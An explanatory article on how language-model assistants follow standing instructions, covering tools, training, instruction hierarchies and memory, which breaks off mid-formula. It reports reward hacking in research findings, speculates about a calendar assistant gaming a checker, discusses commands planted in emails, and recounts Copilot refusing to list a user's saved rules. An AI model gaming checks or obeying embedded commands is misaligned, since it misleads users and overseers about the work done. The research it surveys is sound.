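# Teaching a language-model assistant behaviour through natural-language instruction

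## What it means to teach an assistant by telling it

A language-model assistant is a program that answers requests typed in ordinary language and, where it has access to services such as email or a calendar, acts on them. Users can also change how the assistant behaves later by typing instructions in ordinary language. A user who writes "check my calendar for conflicts before you add an event" is giving a standing instruction, a rule stated once that the assistant is expected to follow on later occasions. For most of the history of personal computing, anyone who wanted this behaviour needed a setting that a programmer had already built, or had to write a script.

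### One request, step by step

Suppose the rule is in place and the user types "add lunch with Ana on Friday at noon". The assistant's language comes from the model, a very large mathematical function that takes in text and computes, piece by piece, the text that should follow. Its response depends on its weights, which are numbers that training fixed before the user opened the program, and on its context, which is the only text it can read. Here the context contains the developer's general instructions, today's date, the standing rule, descriptions of the available tools and the new request. An ordinary program called the harness assembles the context and passes it to the model.

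If all goes well, the model's first output is a tool call, a structured request for ordinary software to carry out. It specifies the list_events tool and a search period of Friday from noon to one o'clock. The harness searches the calendar and adds the result, say a dentist's appointment at 12:30, to the context. The model then runs again on the longer text and writes a message asking whether to book lunch anyway. If the hour had been free, the model would have output a call to create_event with a title, start time and end time, and the harness would have put lunch in the calendar.

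Google offers both tools through a server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for connecting AI applications to outside services. Google's *MCP Reference* defines a tool as a function that an MCP server exposes to a model so that the model can act in the real world, and the server as a proxy that translates between the application and the service. In Google's *MCP Tools Reference*, the arguments of create_event include "summary", "startTime" and "endTime", which are nearly all that is needed to schedule lunch with Ana.

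Google's description of list_events also contains instructions for the model. Time constraints "should not be specified unless requested by the user", and open-ended keyword searches belong to a different tool. This makes the lunch request slightly awkward, because the user asked for a conflict check and never mentioned a time window for the search, although most people would say that the rule implies one. The model has to reach the same reading from two texts that different people wrote for different purposes.

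### Where a behaviour can live

The conflict check could come from the model's weights, text in its context, or code. Its source determines who can change it and how much anyone can rely on it.

A developer could train the model to check a calendar before writing to it. Only the people who train the model can do this, and they need a training run and a round of testing. The change would affect everyone who uses the model, including people who double-book themselves on purpose. Training also only makes the check very likely, so the model may still skip it occasionally, and nobody can tell from the weights when it will.

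Text in the context is far easier to change than the weights. The user and the application's developer can write it, and so can a stranger whose email the assistant reads. New text takes effect at the model's next output. But it works only through the weights, so the sentence about conflicts makes a call to list_events much more likely without guaranteeing it. Text also affects the model only while it stays in the context. If the harness opens a new conversation and leaves the rule out, the model behaves as though the user had never typed it.

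Code gives the firmest guarantee. A programmer could write the harness to search for overlapping events on every create_event request and block the request if it finds one. This kind of check, which programmers call a gate, runs whatever the model outputs. Changing it takes a programmer and a software release, unless someone has built a setting that lets the user change it. The guarantee also covers only the conditions the programmer wrote. Code that compares start and end times will allow a lunch across town that ends at one, even when a meeting at the office starts at one. It may also block the lunch because of an all-day entry for somebody's birthday.

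Most real behaviour depends on a mix of weights, context and code. In the lunch example, the weights supply the ability to turn "Friday at noon" into a date and to act on a rule at all, and that ability has to come from training. The context supplies the rule, and code does the searching and the writing.

### The same rule twice in Outlook

In Microsoft Outlook, users can get nearly the same behaviour by changing a setting or by typing a sentence. The setting is a checkbox that makes Outlook automatically decline invitations that conflict with existing events. It exists only where Microsoft has built it, and users have to find it. On Microsoft's help forum, Michev gave a menu path to the setting in the new and web versions of Outlook, but three weeks later Carlock found no such setting in the web version (Michev and Carlock, 2025).

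The typed version goes through Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. Microsoft's *Calendar Instructions in Outlook and Copilot* lists "Always decline meetings that conflict with existing meetings" as a sentence users can enter in the chat box, along with others for accepting a manager's meetings when the calendar is free or deleting cancelled ones. Copilot shows a confirmation, which the user approves to save the instruction. The trigger, the later event that makes the rule apply, is the arrival of an invitation, whereas the trigger for the rule about lunch with Ana is a request from the user. The instruction runs in the cloud, so it works while the desktop program is closed.

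With Calendar Instructions, the user approves the rule once and Copilot then acts alone. Microsoft's Cowork also schedules meetings from a typed sentence, but the user approves each action before it happens, according to the *Copilot Cowork overview* (2026). Users of Calendar Instructions instead review actions afterwards in a log. In a notice to administrators, Microsoft (2026) described a history that groups Copilot's actions under Accepted, Followed, Declined and Deleted, with an explanation for each action. The University of Iowa (2026) advises its staff to read the log before adding more rules, because they can easily write a rule so broad that Copilot answers invitations they meant to handle themselves.

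A user can turn on both the checkbox and the written instruction, but Microsoft warns that the built-in setting might act before Copilot has evaluated the user's other instructions. For example, suppose a user has ticked the box and also told Copilot to accept every invitation from their manager. If the manager sends an invitation for an hour that is already taken, the setting may decline it before Copilot gets to the instruction to accept it. Microsoft recommends using one approach or the other.

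Microsoft's guide does not explain how much of a saved instruction the model carries out and how much fixed software does. Copilot might translate the sentence once into a structured rule, with fields for the sender and the state of the calendar, and leave ordinary code to apply it. Any misreading would then be in the saved rule from the start, where the confirmation step could catch it. Or Outlook might give the sentence to the model again with every invitation, in which case two similar invitations could get different answers. The notice to administrators describes the feature as using AI "to evaluate calendar events", which suggests that the model evaluates each invitation but is consistent with either design.

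A saved instruction can be hard to find again, as one user found. Koskela (2026) recounts in *How to get Copilot to stop automatically accepting your manager's meetings?* that he clicked a pop-up in Outlook, after which Copilot accepted his manager's invitations before he could intervene. When he asked Copilot how to stop it, Copilot directed him to Outlook's older mail rules, which are unrelated to the feature, and to an almost empty settings page. When he asked which instructions he had given, it refused to answer. He concluded that he could edit the rules only through Copilot, and that he had to call them "email triage" to make progress, since "rules" led to the wrong feature and "instructions" triggered a safeguard. This is a single account of a product that changes often, but it fits the mechanics above. A model can report a saved rule only if the harness has put the rule in its context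 or given it a tool to look the rule up, and the model Koskela used may have called such a tool only when he used the right name.

### From the advice taker to language models

The idea of instructing a program this way dates from the 1950s. *Programs with Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1959) proposed a program called the advice taker, which would hold its knowledge as sentences in a formal logic and draw immediate conclusions from them. Whenever a conclusion was a command, the program would carry it out. McCarthy expected people to improve its behaviour "merely by making statements to it", even if they knew little or nothing about how it worked inside.

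He contrasted this with ordinary programming. A programmer gives a machine a sequence of imperatives, which run fast and don't depend on prior knowledge. People instruct one another mostly in declarative sentences that describe a situation, and add a few imperatives to say what they want. Declaratives let the instructor draw on what the listener already knows. Their order also matters less, so the instructor can add afterthoughts. The calendar rule is grammatically an imperative, but it relies just as heavily on prior knowledge. It doesn't specify which tool to use, which hours to search, or what to do when there is a clash.

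In McCarthy's worked example, a person at a desk needs to get to the airport, and the program has to deduce that the person should walk to the car. In the published *Discussion of the Paper*, the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel called the proposal half-baked. He pointed out that a taxi might be cheaper and that the example left out time. His main objection was that he doubted any program, even with millions of facts in memory, could pick out the ones relevant to an arbitrary problem. McCarthy conceded that practical problems would need a more complex model, but held that the small example already contained the conceptual difficulties and that solving them there would make the rest easy.

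Later researchers got working systems by narrowing the task. *PLOW* (Allen, Chambers and colleagues, 2007) describes an assistant that learned procedures in a web browser from one demonstration with a running commentary. A user who does B because condition A holds will often mention A while talking, whereas the demonstration alone shows only B. The choice of article also helped, since "an address" probably marks an input that will vary, while "the zip code" usually refers to something already mentioned. *Demonstration of PLOW* (2007) prints a full session in which the user shows the system how to find an author's publications, corrects it when it misses some titles and clicks through to the next page of results. PLOW asks when it should stop searching, and the user says that thirty results are enough. PLOW then runs the finished procedure on a new author.

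Outside evaluators gave 16 people one working day to teach any of ten unfamiliar tasks to any of four systems. The participants produced 55 procedures, a little over three each. They made 30 of these with PLOW, whose procedures also scored highest, averaging 2.2 out of 4. Allen and colleagues wrote that users had to persevere to get good results. In *Learning Collaborative Tasks on Textual User Interfaces* (2010), Blaylock, de Beaumont and colleagues adapted PLOW to appointment booking at a US naval hospital. After four hours of training, two corpsmen with no programming experience each taught it three tasks correctly in under two hours. Their simulated booking calls then took an average of 8.7 seconds longer with PLOW than without it, largely because it repeatedly paused to ensure that the screen had finished updating.

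The closest ancestor of the calendar rule is *LIA* (Labutov, Srivastava and Mitchell, 2018), an Android assistant designed to learn rules such as "Update my calendar when there is an important meeting request". LIA translated each sentence into a formal structure and connected it to functions that read or changed the phone's email and calendar. When a taught procedure included a check on the user's availability, LIA asked what to do if the user was busy. It found such gaps by analysing the source code of the calendar functions, where programmers had marked the outcomes it should ask about. *Interactive Task and Concept Learning from Natural Language Instructions and GUI Demonstrations* (2019) describes PUMICE, an agent that similarly asked about vague words. When a user told it to order an iced cappuccino if it was hot, PUMICE asked what "hot" meant, learned from a demonstration how to look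 up the temperature, and kept that procedure for other tasks.

All these agents turned sentences into explicit procedures, which people could inspect and which ran the same way each time. But teaching sessions were long, and the agents' understanding of language was brittle. LIA stored each new command as a grammar rule, so it might fail to parse a later request worded differently, as Labutov and colleagues acknowledged.

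Large language models removed most of that labour. A model trained on a vast body of text treats "put Ana in for Friday lunch" and "book Ana, Fri 12" as much the same request, and it can identify conflicts reasonably well before anyone defines them. The harness can therefore store the user's sentence unchanged. In the simplest design, the model interprets that sentence afresh each time, and there is no underlying procedure for the user to inspect. LIA asked about the busy case because a programmer had flagged it, whereas a language model may ask or may settle the matter without mentioning it. Bar-Hillel's problem of selecting the relevant facts has also changed, because nobody writes a procedure for it. The model selects them while computing its next output, usually well but with no guarantee.

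Suppose the user types the calendar rule on a Monday and, three weeks later, asks for lunch with Ana in a new conversation. The harness must have stored the rule and must load it into the new conversation's context. The model must recognise that the rule applies to "add lunch", although the request contains neither "calendar" nor "conflict". It must also interpret the rule, deciding, for instance, whether a tentative hold on Friday at noon counts as a conflict. Then it must call list_events before create_event and use the result. A failure at any of these steps can cause the same double-booking on Friday, and the user can't tell from the calendar entry alone which step failed.

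## How training gives a model the ability to follow new instructions

Typing the calendar rule adds a sentence to the model's context but doesn't change its weights. Whether that sentence changes the assistant's behaviour as the user wanted depends on how the model was trained.

### How a sentence changes the next output

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software picks one, usually a likely one, and the model runs again on the longer text. The probability of a whole output $y$, given a context $x$, is the product of these steps:

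$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $y_t$ for the token at position $t$, and $y_{<t}$ for the tokens already written. A user can't change $\theta$ but can add to $x$. The formula also covers tool calls, since the model writes a tool's name and arguments as tokens, which the harness reads.

If the context holds the request for lunch with Ana and the tool descriptions but no rule, the model might give a probability of 0.85 to opening with a create_event call and 0.05 to opening with list_events. Adding the rule might change those to 0.03 and 0.94. These figures are invented, and real ones would vary with the model and the wording. Once the harness adds the search result to the context, that text also affects the probabilities, and a dentist's appointment at 12:30 makes the model far more likely to ask the user a question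 than to book the lunch. If the harness leaves the rule out next time, the opening probabilities return to 0.85 and 0.05.

Language can also change a model permanently if developers train on it. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) sorts methods by when the language takes effect. A comment such as "Step 3 has an error" redirects the current task but leaves the model unchanged for future tasks. The user's calendar rule also works without changing the model. A judgement that one response is better than another can become training data, which alters the weights and so affects every later conversation.

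The formula doesn't explain why the probabilities move in a useful direction. Adding the rule would also shift the outputs of a model with random weights, but that shift would be noise.

### From predicting text to answering requests

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model predicts each token of a huge collection of documents from the tokens before it. The training software adjusts the weights to reduce this loss:

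$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

When a model is pretrained on the sentence "The call clashed with my dentist's appointment, so I moved it", its loss is lower the more probability it gives to "moved" after the preceding words. Predicting the word well requires something like knowledge of what people do about clashes, and a model that sees many such sentences learns a good deal about calendars. It also sees exam questions with answers and forum requests with replies, where the later text depends on an instruction in the earlier text. A pretrained model can therefore already follow some instructions. But it may equally well continue the calendar rule with "Confirm the time zone before you send an invitation", as though the rule were one item in a list of tips for secretaries, because that continuation is plausible and pretraining rewards only plausibility.

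Supervised fine-tuning, or instruction tuning, narrows the range of continuations. Developers collect pairs of an instruction $x$ and a good response $y$, and train with the same loss counted only over the response:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

One pair might contain the instruction "Answer in French: when is the next full moon?" and an answer in French. For an assistant with tools, the response might be a list_events call in the exact format the harness accepts. Because different instructions go with different responses, a model that ignored the instruction would have a high loss across the collection. Learning to use the instruction's meaning lowers the loss on all the pairs at once, and the model can then also follow instructions that aren't in the collection.

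Fine-tuning of this kind only shows the model other people's good answers. Reinforcement learning starts from answers the model generates itself, and a reward determines which of them become more likely. When the reward comes from human preferences, people first compare two responses to the same request. Developers then train a second model, the reward model $r_\phi$, to give the preferred response $y_w$ a higher score than the rejected one $y_l$:

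$$L(\phi) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x, y_w) - r_\phi(x, y_l)\big)$$

The function $\sigma$ turns a difference in scores into a probability. Suppose one response to the lunch request mentions the dentist's appointment and asks what to do, while the other books the lunch without a word. If the reward model scores them 2.0 and 0.5, it predicts that a person would choose the first about 82% of the time. The assistant's model, which researchers call the policy $\pi_\theta$, then trains to maximise

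$$\mathbb{E}\big[r_\phi(x, y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The second term penalises the policy for drifting away from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, the policy could learn to produce odd text that happens to score well. A common alternative, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the policy directly on the pairs, without a reward model.

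OpenAI combined supervised fine-tuning and preference training in InstructGPT, which Ouyang and colleagues described in 2022. Tayal and colleagues report that a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights) outperformed the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. A small pretrained model could evidently already produce much of what users wanted, and the further training made it likely to do so. InstructGPT learned from judgements pooled across many comparisons, whereas training on a single user's feedback risks making the model apply a correction to cases the user never had in mind.

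### Rewards that a program can check

Human comparisons are slow to collect, and people disagree about which response is better. IFEval, a test that Zhou and colleagues published in 2023, uses only requirements that need no judge. It has 25 templates for constraints on a response, such as a maximum length or a required keyword, and a short Python function checks each one.

Developers soon used the same kind of function to compute rewards. If a request carries constraints $c_1, \dots, c_n$ and the checker $v_i$ returns 1 when the response meets constraint $c_i$ and 0 otherwise, a simple reward is the share of constraints met:

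$$r(c, y) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i(c_i, y)$$

Suppose a request asks for a meeting summary of at most 50 words that includes the word "agenda". A 48-word summary without "agenda" meets one of the two requirements and scores 0.5. In a widely used method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model writes several responses to the same request, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. If four summaries score 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, the first becomes more likely and the last less likely. If all four score the same, the model learns nothing from them. This is one of the weaknesses that *MDP-GRPO* (2026) tries to fix by drawing responses at several levels of randomness.

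Developers can produce such training data in bulk. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, gave a large model a hand-written pool of single constraints. The model combined them into requests with two to six constraints each and wrote the Python checkers.

The constraints in these collections look little like the calendar rule, which concerns the order of two actions. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) counts 8,887 constraints in about 5,000 prompts from one training set, and all the types it counts concern wording or layout. About 31% require the response to contain given text, 22% fix the number of paragraphs and 18% fix the opening. A programmer could write a checker for the order of the calendar actions, with a reward of 1 if a list_events call for the right hours precedes every create_event call. But the programmer would have to decide in advance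 whether a tentative hold counts as a conflict. *MDP-GRPO* acknowledges that rewards from automatic checkers do not extend naturally to underspecified constraints, meaning those that leave open a choice affecting what the assistant should do.

### Constraints absent from training

A user's standing instruction is usually one that no developer trained on, so it matters whether training on some constraints helps a model follow others. High scores on IFEval don't show whether it does, because developers had begun to train on the test's templates. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) introduced IFBench, a 300-prompt test that combines 58 new constraints with unreleased user prompts. One constraint requires the response to contain two declarative sentences for every question it asks. At the time, models with as few as two billion parameters scored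 above 80% on IFEval, while leading models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50% on IFBench.

Pyatkin and colleagues then trained models on the IFEval constraints and 29 others, none of which appear in IFBench. The score of Tülu 3, an eight-billion-parameter model, rose from 81.1 to 92.2 on IFEval and from 25.5 to 44.6 on IFBench. The training carried over to unfamiliar constraints, but the model still failed more than half of the IFBench prompts. Its gains on IFBench also varied by type of constraint, rising from 7.0 to 48.1 on word-level constraints and from 13.3 to 36.7 on sentence-level ones.

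Variety in the training data helped. Training on requests with up to five or six constraints gave better results than training on simpler ones, even though IFBench never combines more than two. In another experiment, a model trained on limits of 20 to 40 sentences and tested on limits of 1 to 20 did worse than one trained on the test range. A model trained on a wider range that included the test values did as well as the one trained on the test range, or better. Some of what the first model learned was evidently tied to the numbers in its training data. *VerIF* (2025) reports a more encouraging result, in which training on five broad types of constraint improved performance on most of the types in IFEval, including some outside the five.

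The choice of training method mattered less for unfamiliar constraints than for familiar ones. With the same starting model and prompts, GRPO scored 89.65 and DPO scored 79.67 on IFEval, which tests familiar constraints. On IFBench, which tests unfamiliar ones, GRPO scored 30.6 and DPO scored 29.3.

This training also lowers general answer quality, which the constraint scores don't measure. Tülu 3's score on AlpacaEval 2, a test of that quality, fell from 33.5 to 21.3. Pyatkin and colleagues give an example in which they asked the model a question about pricing flowers and required certain keywords, bold type and a minimum length. The model repeated the keywords in bold and never addressed the question. Researchers call this reward hacking, because the response earns the reward without doing the task the reward was meant to measure. Adding a preference reward raised the AlpacaEval score to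 31.6 but lowered the IFBench score to 30, losing most of the gain on unfamiliar constraints.

The same fault appears in much newer models. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) used three strong models to grade how well responses to IFBench prompts answered the underlying request. The frontier models that met more constraints tended to give worse answers. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for instance, scored 9.33 out of 10 for an explanation written without a constraint. When the prompt also required exactly five numbers, it returned "No. 0 1 2 3 4," which passed the checker but scored 2.00 for quality.

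Yoon and colleagues trace the problem to a missing term. By Bayes' rule, the best response $y$ to a request $x$ with constraint $c$ maximises

$$\log p(c \mid y, x) + \log p(y \mid x)$$

The first term is high when the response meets the constraint, and the second when the response is a likely answer to the request alone. A checker's reward omits the second term. Training Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, on the checker's reward lowered the average log-probability per token under the request alone from −1.50 to −5.91. The original model would have given a typical token of its own answers a probability of about 22%, and a typical token of the trained model's answers about 0.3%.

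Simply adding the second term to the reward failed, because repetitive text is also predictable. The average response grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens, while quality halved. The team's method, CALIF, therefore uses a range set by two answers that the model writes before training, one with the constraint and one without. The software records how likely each answer is given the request alone. A new response that earns any reward from the checker gets a small bonus if its likelihood falls between these two values, and its reward drops to zero if its likelihood exceeds the higher one.

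The results below are averages over five model configurations. The last column counts improvements over the untrained model on three other benchmarks, which use broader criteria than the checkers.

| Training | Constraints met (0–100) | Answer quality (1–10) | Broader measures improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 26.98 | 4.51 | – |
| Checker reward only | 44.93 | 2.96 | 14 of 45 |
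| CALIF | 34.64 | 4.59 | 40 of 45 |

The checker reward produced the model that obeyed the most constraints, but by most measures that model was worse at following instructions in general. CALIF avoided this loss but kept less than half of the gain in constraints met. The largest model in these experiments had eight billion parameters, and GPT-5.6 Sol, an AI model, graded the quality.

All these tests grade written responses, so they apply to the calendar rule only by analogy, but the analogy is close enough to suggest a risk. If a developer rewarded an assistant for any list_events call before create_event, the assistant could learn to search an arbitrary hour and then book the lunch during the dentist's appointment.

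### Whose instruction counts

When the user asks for lunch with Ana, the context may also contain the developer's instructions and several emails, with some of the email text phrased as commands. Chat software labels each message with a role, and developers train models to rank the roles. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) gives OpenAI's order, from highest authority to lowest, as system, developer, user, tool. The system message comes from the model's provider, and tool messages contain whatever a tool returned, such as an email or a web page.

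They define the ranking precisely. Start with the set $R$ of all possible responses and go down the order one role at a time. If $A$ is the set of responses that satisfy the current role's instructions, then

$$R \leftarrow R \cap A \quad \text{provided that } R \cap A \neq \emptyset$$

Where the two sets have no response in common, $R$ stays as it was.

Suppose the developer's message requires the user's approval before any booking. The calendar rule is compatible with that, so the remaining responses both check the calendar and ask for approval. If an email then contains an instruction to book the meeting without checking, no remaining response satisfies it, so the instruction is ignored. Taken literally, though, the formula would also have the assistant follow a command in a stranger's email if no higher-ranked instruction contradicted it. Ranking alone can't determine whether the assistant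 should take orders from email at all.

*Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026), reviewing earlier benchmarks, notes that performance drops sharply when instructions conflict and that stating in the prompt which instructions take priority helps little. Guo and colleagues instead trained GPT-5-Mini with reinforcement learning on deliberately simple tasks. In each task, a high-priority message sets a requirement that Python code can check, another model writes a conflicting message of lower priority, and the reward depends on whether the response meets the requirement. A model could score well on these tasks by refusing everything, so they added others in which refusal counts as failure.

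The model resolved 94.1% of conflicts correctly after training, up from 84.1%, averaged over 16 benchmarks. Its score rose from 83% to 95% in a test of conflicts between developer and user, but stayed at 86% in a test of conflicts between system and developer. In ordinary conversation, however, its win rate against an older OpenAI model fell from 71% to 66%.

Training also has to teach the model to choose between conflicting instructions by their role, not their content. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) describes a way to do this using pairs of incompatible text-processing instructions, such as putting a passage in capitals and putting it in lower case. A program generates the correct output for each instruction, and the output for the one in the system role becomes the preferred response. Swapping the roles gives a second example with the preference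 reversed, so a model that always favoured capitals would get one of the two wrong.

The companies publish the priorities they are aiming for. OpenAI's are in its Model Spec, which it revised on October 29, 2026. In March, OpenAI had explained that every instruction has an authority level and that the model should prioritise "the letter and spirit" of higher-level instructions. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that, under the revised version, OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both. A new subsection explains how conversations and memories should inform the model's understanding of what people want. OpenAI's reason, given in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, is that models need good judgement in situations their instructions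 don't address.

In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compares the two versions of the Spec line by line and finds them similar in practice. He also complains that many of the new examples are too easy to teach a model much about hard cases. The Spec describes a target, and OpenAI acknowledged that its current models do not yet fully reflect it and that the company is looking for new training methods, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), which cites a Reuters story.

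Anthropic relies more on judgement than on a fixed order. Its model Claude works for three kinds of "principals": Anthropic itself, the operators who build products on Claude, and the end users. Anthropic gives Claude heuristics for weighing helpfulness to them against other values. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), the company says it hopes Claude will usually understand its situation well enough to construct any rules Anthropic might write. Claude also uses the document's principles during training to critique and revise its own responses (Fortune, 2026).

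Suppose that three weeks after giving the calendar rule, the user types "put Ana in for Friday at noon, don't bother checking". Both instructions come from the same user, so ranking by role doesn't settle which one to follow. An earlier version of the Model Spec resolved conflicts within a level by preferring explicit instructions to implicit ones, and then later ones to earlier ones. Under that ordering, the assistant books the lunch without checking. A sensible reading of the user's intent gives the same result, and also suggests that the exception covers only this lunch and the rule still applies to the next event.

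The outcome would be different if the developer had required a conflict check before every booking, because that requirement would outrank the user's waiver. *Prompt Governance?* (2026) puts the preferences users save in a product at the lowest level of authority, where instructions from the companies above routinely constrain them.

Varshney and Yadav (2026) found in *StateWise* that training on constraints can make models more likely to keep obeying a rule the user has withdrawn. Finer ranks might help where message roles are too coarse to determine which instruction takes priority. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes that the harness attach a numerical privilege to any stretch of text, even within one message. The harness could then rank today's request above a saved note from the same user, although the model would still need to be able to follow the ranking.

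### What an instruction looks like inside the model

Between the context and the next token, the model computes a long list of numbers for each token at each of its layers. These numbers, its activations, are where an instruction has its effect, and researchers can read and alter them. In a common experiment they run the same requests with and without an instruction, record the activations $h_\ell$ at layer $\ell$, and take the average difference:

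$$v_\ell = \overline{h_\ell(\text{request with instruction})} - \overline{h_\ell(\text{request alone})}$$

Researchers then leave the instruction out and add a multiple of the vector $v_\ell$ to the activations while the model writes. If the output still follows the instruction, the vector reproduces at least part of the instruction's effect. This technique is called activation steering. *vLLM Hook v1* (2026) packages it for software that runs language models, so that a developer can set the layers and strength for each request.

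*Enhancing Instruction-Following Capabilities in Seq2Seq Models* (2025) tested a variant on FLAN-T5, a family of older and much smaller models. The benchmark, MemoTrap, sets an instruction against a memorised phrase, for example by asking for a well-known proverb with an unfamiliar last word. The experimenters derived a direction associated with compliance from one set of examples, then added it at every layer that generates output while testing the models on a separate set. Performance improved greatly at every model size tested, and the largest model reported, which has under a billion parameters, came close to solving the benchmark. The models had therefore represented the instruction in a form that could override the memorised ending, but too weakly to do so without the added direction.

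The result is causal evidence, which is stronger than a correlation between activations and behaviour, but it shows only that pushing activations in a certain direction is enough to change the output. The model may use a different mechanism when it reads an instruction. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) connects steering with the way models learn from examples in their context, but acknowledges that it is unclear precisely why steering works. A general push towards compliance is also much simpler than the calendar rule, which has a condition (the user wants to add an event), an action (search the calendar) and a set order. Adding one averaged vector at every token might make the assistant search the calendar all the time, even when the user asks for a poem.

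### What the user's sentence added

When an assistant follows the ten-word instruction "check my calendar for conflicts before you add an event", most of what it does comes from training. Pretraining taught the model what "conflict" means, that lunch is an event, and that a person can be busy at noon on Friday. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning taught it to treat such a sentence as something to act on, to write a valid list_events call, and to rank the sentence against a line in an email. The harness supplied the tool descriptions and the code that runs the tools.

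The user decided that the model should check for clashes before booking an event. The weights contain no record of this user's preference. If the user had written "add events without checking, I sort out clashes myself", the same weights would have made the model likely to book without checking.

Tayal and colleagues point out that one instruction can refer to an extended skill, a single step or a basic command. The calendar rule is ambiguous in the same way, since "check" might mean one search of the exact hour or a look at the whole afternoon, including travel time. The model's training makes some readings more likely than others, so switching to a new model can change how the assistant applies the rule even if the user's wording stays the same.

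## How an instruction given in chat is stored and reloaded

A new conversation starts without the calendar rule, so the harness must load a saved copy for the rule to affect the request for lunch with Ana. The harness gives the model the whole context each time the model runs, so a stored sentence takes up room on every run, even when the user only wants a poem. The calendar rule takes up only about a dozen tokens, which is negligible, but a few hundred such rules would take up a significant amount of room.

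### Custom instructions

The simplest store is a text box in the settings, whose contents the harness adds to every chat. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Custom Instructions* gives a limit of 1,500 characters on the Free and Go plans and 5,000 on plans such as Plus and Business. English averages roughly four characters per token, so a full box takes up about 375 or 1,250 tokens in each context. The user can read, edit or delete the text, and changes take effect immediately, even in existing conversations. Because ordinary code loads the text, the model receives the rule in the user's own words every time, although it may still fail to follow it.

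Gemini has a similar list, which Google calls "Instructions for Gemini" or, in some regions, "Saved info". Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* gives the example "Always give me vegetarian recipes". Users can type such a rule in the settings or ask Gemini during a chat to remember it, and they can edit or delete it in the settings. The rule stays there until they delete it, according to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*. A response that draws on the list usually shows "Your saved info" among its sources, but Google warns that this label is occasionally wrong.

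A saved rule works only in the products that load it. Google stores instructions for Gemini in Workspace, its suite of office programs, separately from those for the Gemini app, and *Customize Gemini in Workspace's responses with your instructions* says that the two sets do not sync. The Workspace set first worked in Docs. *Custom instructions for Gemini in Workspace now available in more apps* (2026) reports that Google extended it in September to Drive, Chat, Slides, Sheets and Gmail, but does not mention Calendar. A user who saves the calendar rule in the Gemini app and then asks Gemini in Gmail to book the lunch may not get a conflict check.

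Privacy controls can also switch a rule off. Gemini subscribers who use Personal Intelligence, which draws on their other Google apps, can disable it for a single chat. According to Google, Gemini then uses none of their saved instructions, past chats or connected apps in that chat. Someone who does this to keep Gemini out of their email also turns off the calendar rule for that chat, perhaps without realising it.

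### Notes that the model writes

A user who types the calendar rule in a chat may never open the settings, so memory features have the model save the rule as a note. The model's weights determine whether it saves a note and how it words it. The note may be vaguer or broader than what the user typed.

According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, Claude saves notes by topic while the user chats, and the user can also tell it to "remember this". An older version, which some Enterprise customers still have, summarises conversations every 24 hours. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* describes the notes as short files that users can read, edit and delete in the settings. Claude can use a new note from the next conversation onwards. Anthropic does not explain whether the harness loads every topic at the start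 of a conversation or only the ones that seem relevant, so users can't work out how many tokens the notes use.

Claude keeps a separate memory for each project, a workspace for related chats, so a calendar rule saved in a thesis project won't affect chats elsewhere. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's tool for delegating longer tasks, uses the same memory as ordinary chats when it runs in the cloud, but no memory when it runs on the user's computer.

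OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* describes two systems. The older one keeps an explicit list of saved memories. The newer one continually updates a broader summary of what might be useful, drawing on past chats and, depending on the plan, files and connected apps. The user can read and correct a high-level version of this summary, but this version may leave out details that ChatGPT can still use. ChatGPT searches the user's history for relevant context only when that is likely to improve the answer, so the number of tokens used varies from one response to the next.

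It is risky to store a rule that the user wants to keep in a summary that changes as the software reassesses what is useful. For the older system, OpenAI advised users to put anything ChatGPT should always remember in saved memories, because ChatGPT does not retain every detail from past chats. Custom instructions would be even safer for the calendar rule because the harness adds them to every chat.

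OpenAI judges its memory feature partly by whether ChatGPT acts on a preference the user mentioned earlier, such as by suggesting suitable restaurants to a vegetarian. The score on this measure rose from 55.3% in 2025 to 71.3% in 2026, according to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*. The score for factual recall was higher in both years, at 67.9% and then 82.8%, which suggests that remembering a preference is easier than acting on it.

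*DyadMem*, a test of long-term memory, looks separately at what models save and what they do with it. For this test, Tao, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *DyadMem*, generated about 51,000 conversations and annotated what an assistant should record from each. One type of note covers procedures for working with a particular user, which is where the calendar rule would belong. If $B_{t-1}$ is the set of notes before conversation $t$, the correct set afterwards is

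$$B_t = \mathrm{Dedup}\Big(\big[(B_{t-1} \cup C_t) \setminus L_t\big] \cup A_t\Big)$$

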